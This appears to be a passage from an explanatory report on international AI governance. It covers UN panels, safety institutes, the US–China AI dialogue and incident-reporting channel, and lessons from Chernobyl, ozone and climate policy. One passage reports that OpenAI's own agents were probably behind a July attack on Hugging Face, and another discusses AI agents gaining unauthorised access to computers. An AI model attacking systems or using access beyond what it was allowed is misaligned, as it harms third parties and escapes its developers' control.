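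Five countries already had the bomb when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, and its negotiators had to accept that. Delay could do more harm with AI. Nuclear weapons spread slowly because building one takes a large industrial effort, whereas thousands of people could copy a dangerous open-weight model in a day. Waiting until after a crisis to reach an agreement also worked for nuclear weapons only because the first great crisis ended without a war. People who fear that the first serious AI disaster could be permanent have good reason not to count on an agreement afterwards.

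### What exists now

| Body | Members | Task | Limits on its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** | 40 experts serving as individuals for three years, at most two of any nationality | A yearly summary of research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects | Doesn't prescribe policy; covers only non-military AI |
| **UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance** | All UN member states, with companies and civil society taking part | A yearly meeting to compare policies | Its conclusions bind nobody; covers only non-military AI |
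| **International AI Safety Report** | More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, with advisers from over 30 countries | Regular reviews of the evidence on general-purpose AI | Makes no policy recommendations |
| **Network of national AI institutes** | At its launch, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Shared testing methods and joint tests | No authority over developers or members |

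The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. It scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027, with the panel's findings meant to inform the discussions. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel can't demand documents or access to models, so it relies on what companies publish about frontier systems.

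The International AI Safety Report overlaps with the work of the UN panel, but it started earlier and is produced faster. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and staff from Britain's AI Security Institute run it. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between them. The UN panel answers to nearly every government, so its findings may carry more weight in countries that had little part in the report.

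The international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members run the same tests on the same models and compare methods, which is useful because small differences in set-up can change a score. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Each member pays for its own institute.

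China wasn't a founding member of the network, and the United States voted against the UN panel. Countries may also be forming rival groups. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. An agreement that restrains frontier developers would therefore probably have to start with the two leading powers.

### The US–China channel

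American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, before Trump returned to office. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). When President Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in terminology, because the US government now calls AI "super intelligence".

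Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and assign technical staff to do it. On 17 November, two days before the presidents met again, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

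The July attack on Hugging Face shows why domestic reporting comes first. OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been Chinese, the White House could have truthfully denied knowing of an American attack throughout that week. Once OpenAI had worked it out, no federal law would have required the company to tell the White House.

Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, which would include an attack of this kind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but might exclude the near misses that come before a disaster, as California's reporting law did.

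Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue has produced little so far. After meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reported that he gave no details of what these would be, when negotiators would draft them or how they would apply. China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

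Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that use AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". These commitments differ, since the second would allow autonomy in minor operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency quoted Xi more generally, as wanting AI to remain under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

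An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai cites reports that trade negotiators now do most of the coordination on AI. Because they meet often, the dialogue has a fairly stable venue. But the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology just before the Shenzhen meeting, and the two countries' trade truce faces a deadline in January. If the trade talks collapse, the AI talks could end too.

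A hotline is also useful only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency happens.

### Do weak bodies lead to strong ones?

None of these bodies can order a developer to do anything. Supporters see them as a first stage, in which officials learn the subject and get to know one another. Sceptics worry that a government under pressure to act can point to a panel or a dialogue instead.

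The best evidence for the supporters comes from the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. The Soviet Union kept quiet about it until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments had adopted a treaty requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and it took effect in October. They moved so quickly partly because the IAEA already existed and had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before, though few governments had paid much attention to them until the accident.

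Governments followed a similar course in protecting the ozone layer. In 1985 they signed a convention that committed them to little more than cooperation and research, and two years later they added binding limits in the Montreal Protocol.

Climate policy is better evidence for the sceptics. The IPCC has produced widely respected assessments since 1990, but global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half over the same period. This shows that agreement on facts can last for decades without producing enough restraint. It doesn't prove that the panel took the place of stronger action, because cutting emissions is expensive and governments might have done even less without the panel. Pacing frontier AI looks more like cutting emissions than like reporting accidents, since the countries that hold back would give up something valuable.

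The US–China dialogue probably isn't displacing a binding agreement for now, because one doesn't seem to have been within reach. Trump rejected international regulation before the dialogue began and again in Shenzhen. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. The dialogue could displace a binding agreement if a serious accident made both governments willing to accept limits, but they settled for another round of talks.

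Governments can reduce this risk by having weak bodies do work that a stronger agreement would need. The network of institutes could develop common tests, and American and Chinese engineers could try to break each other's verification devices. Talks limited to exchanging views will leave a later agreement much less to build on.
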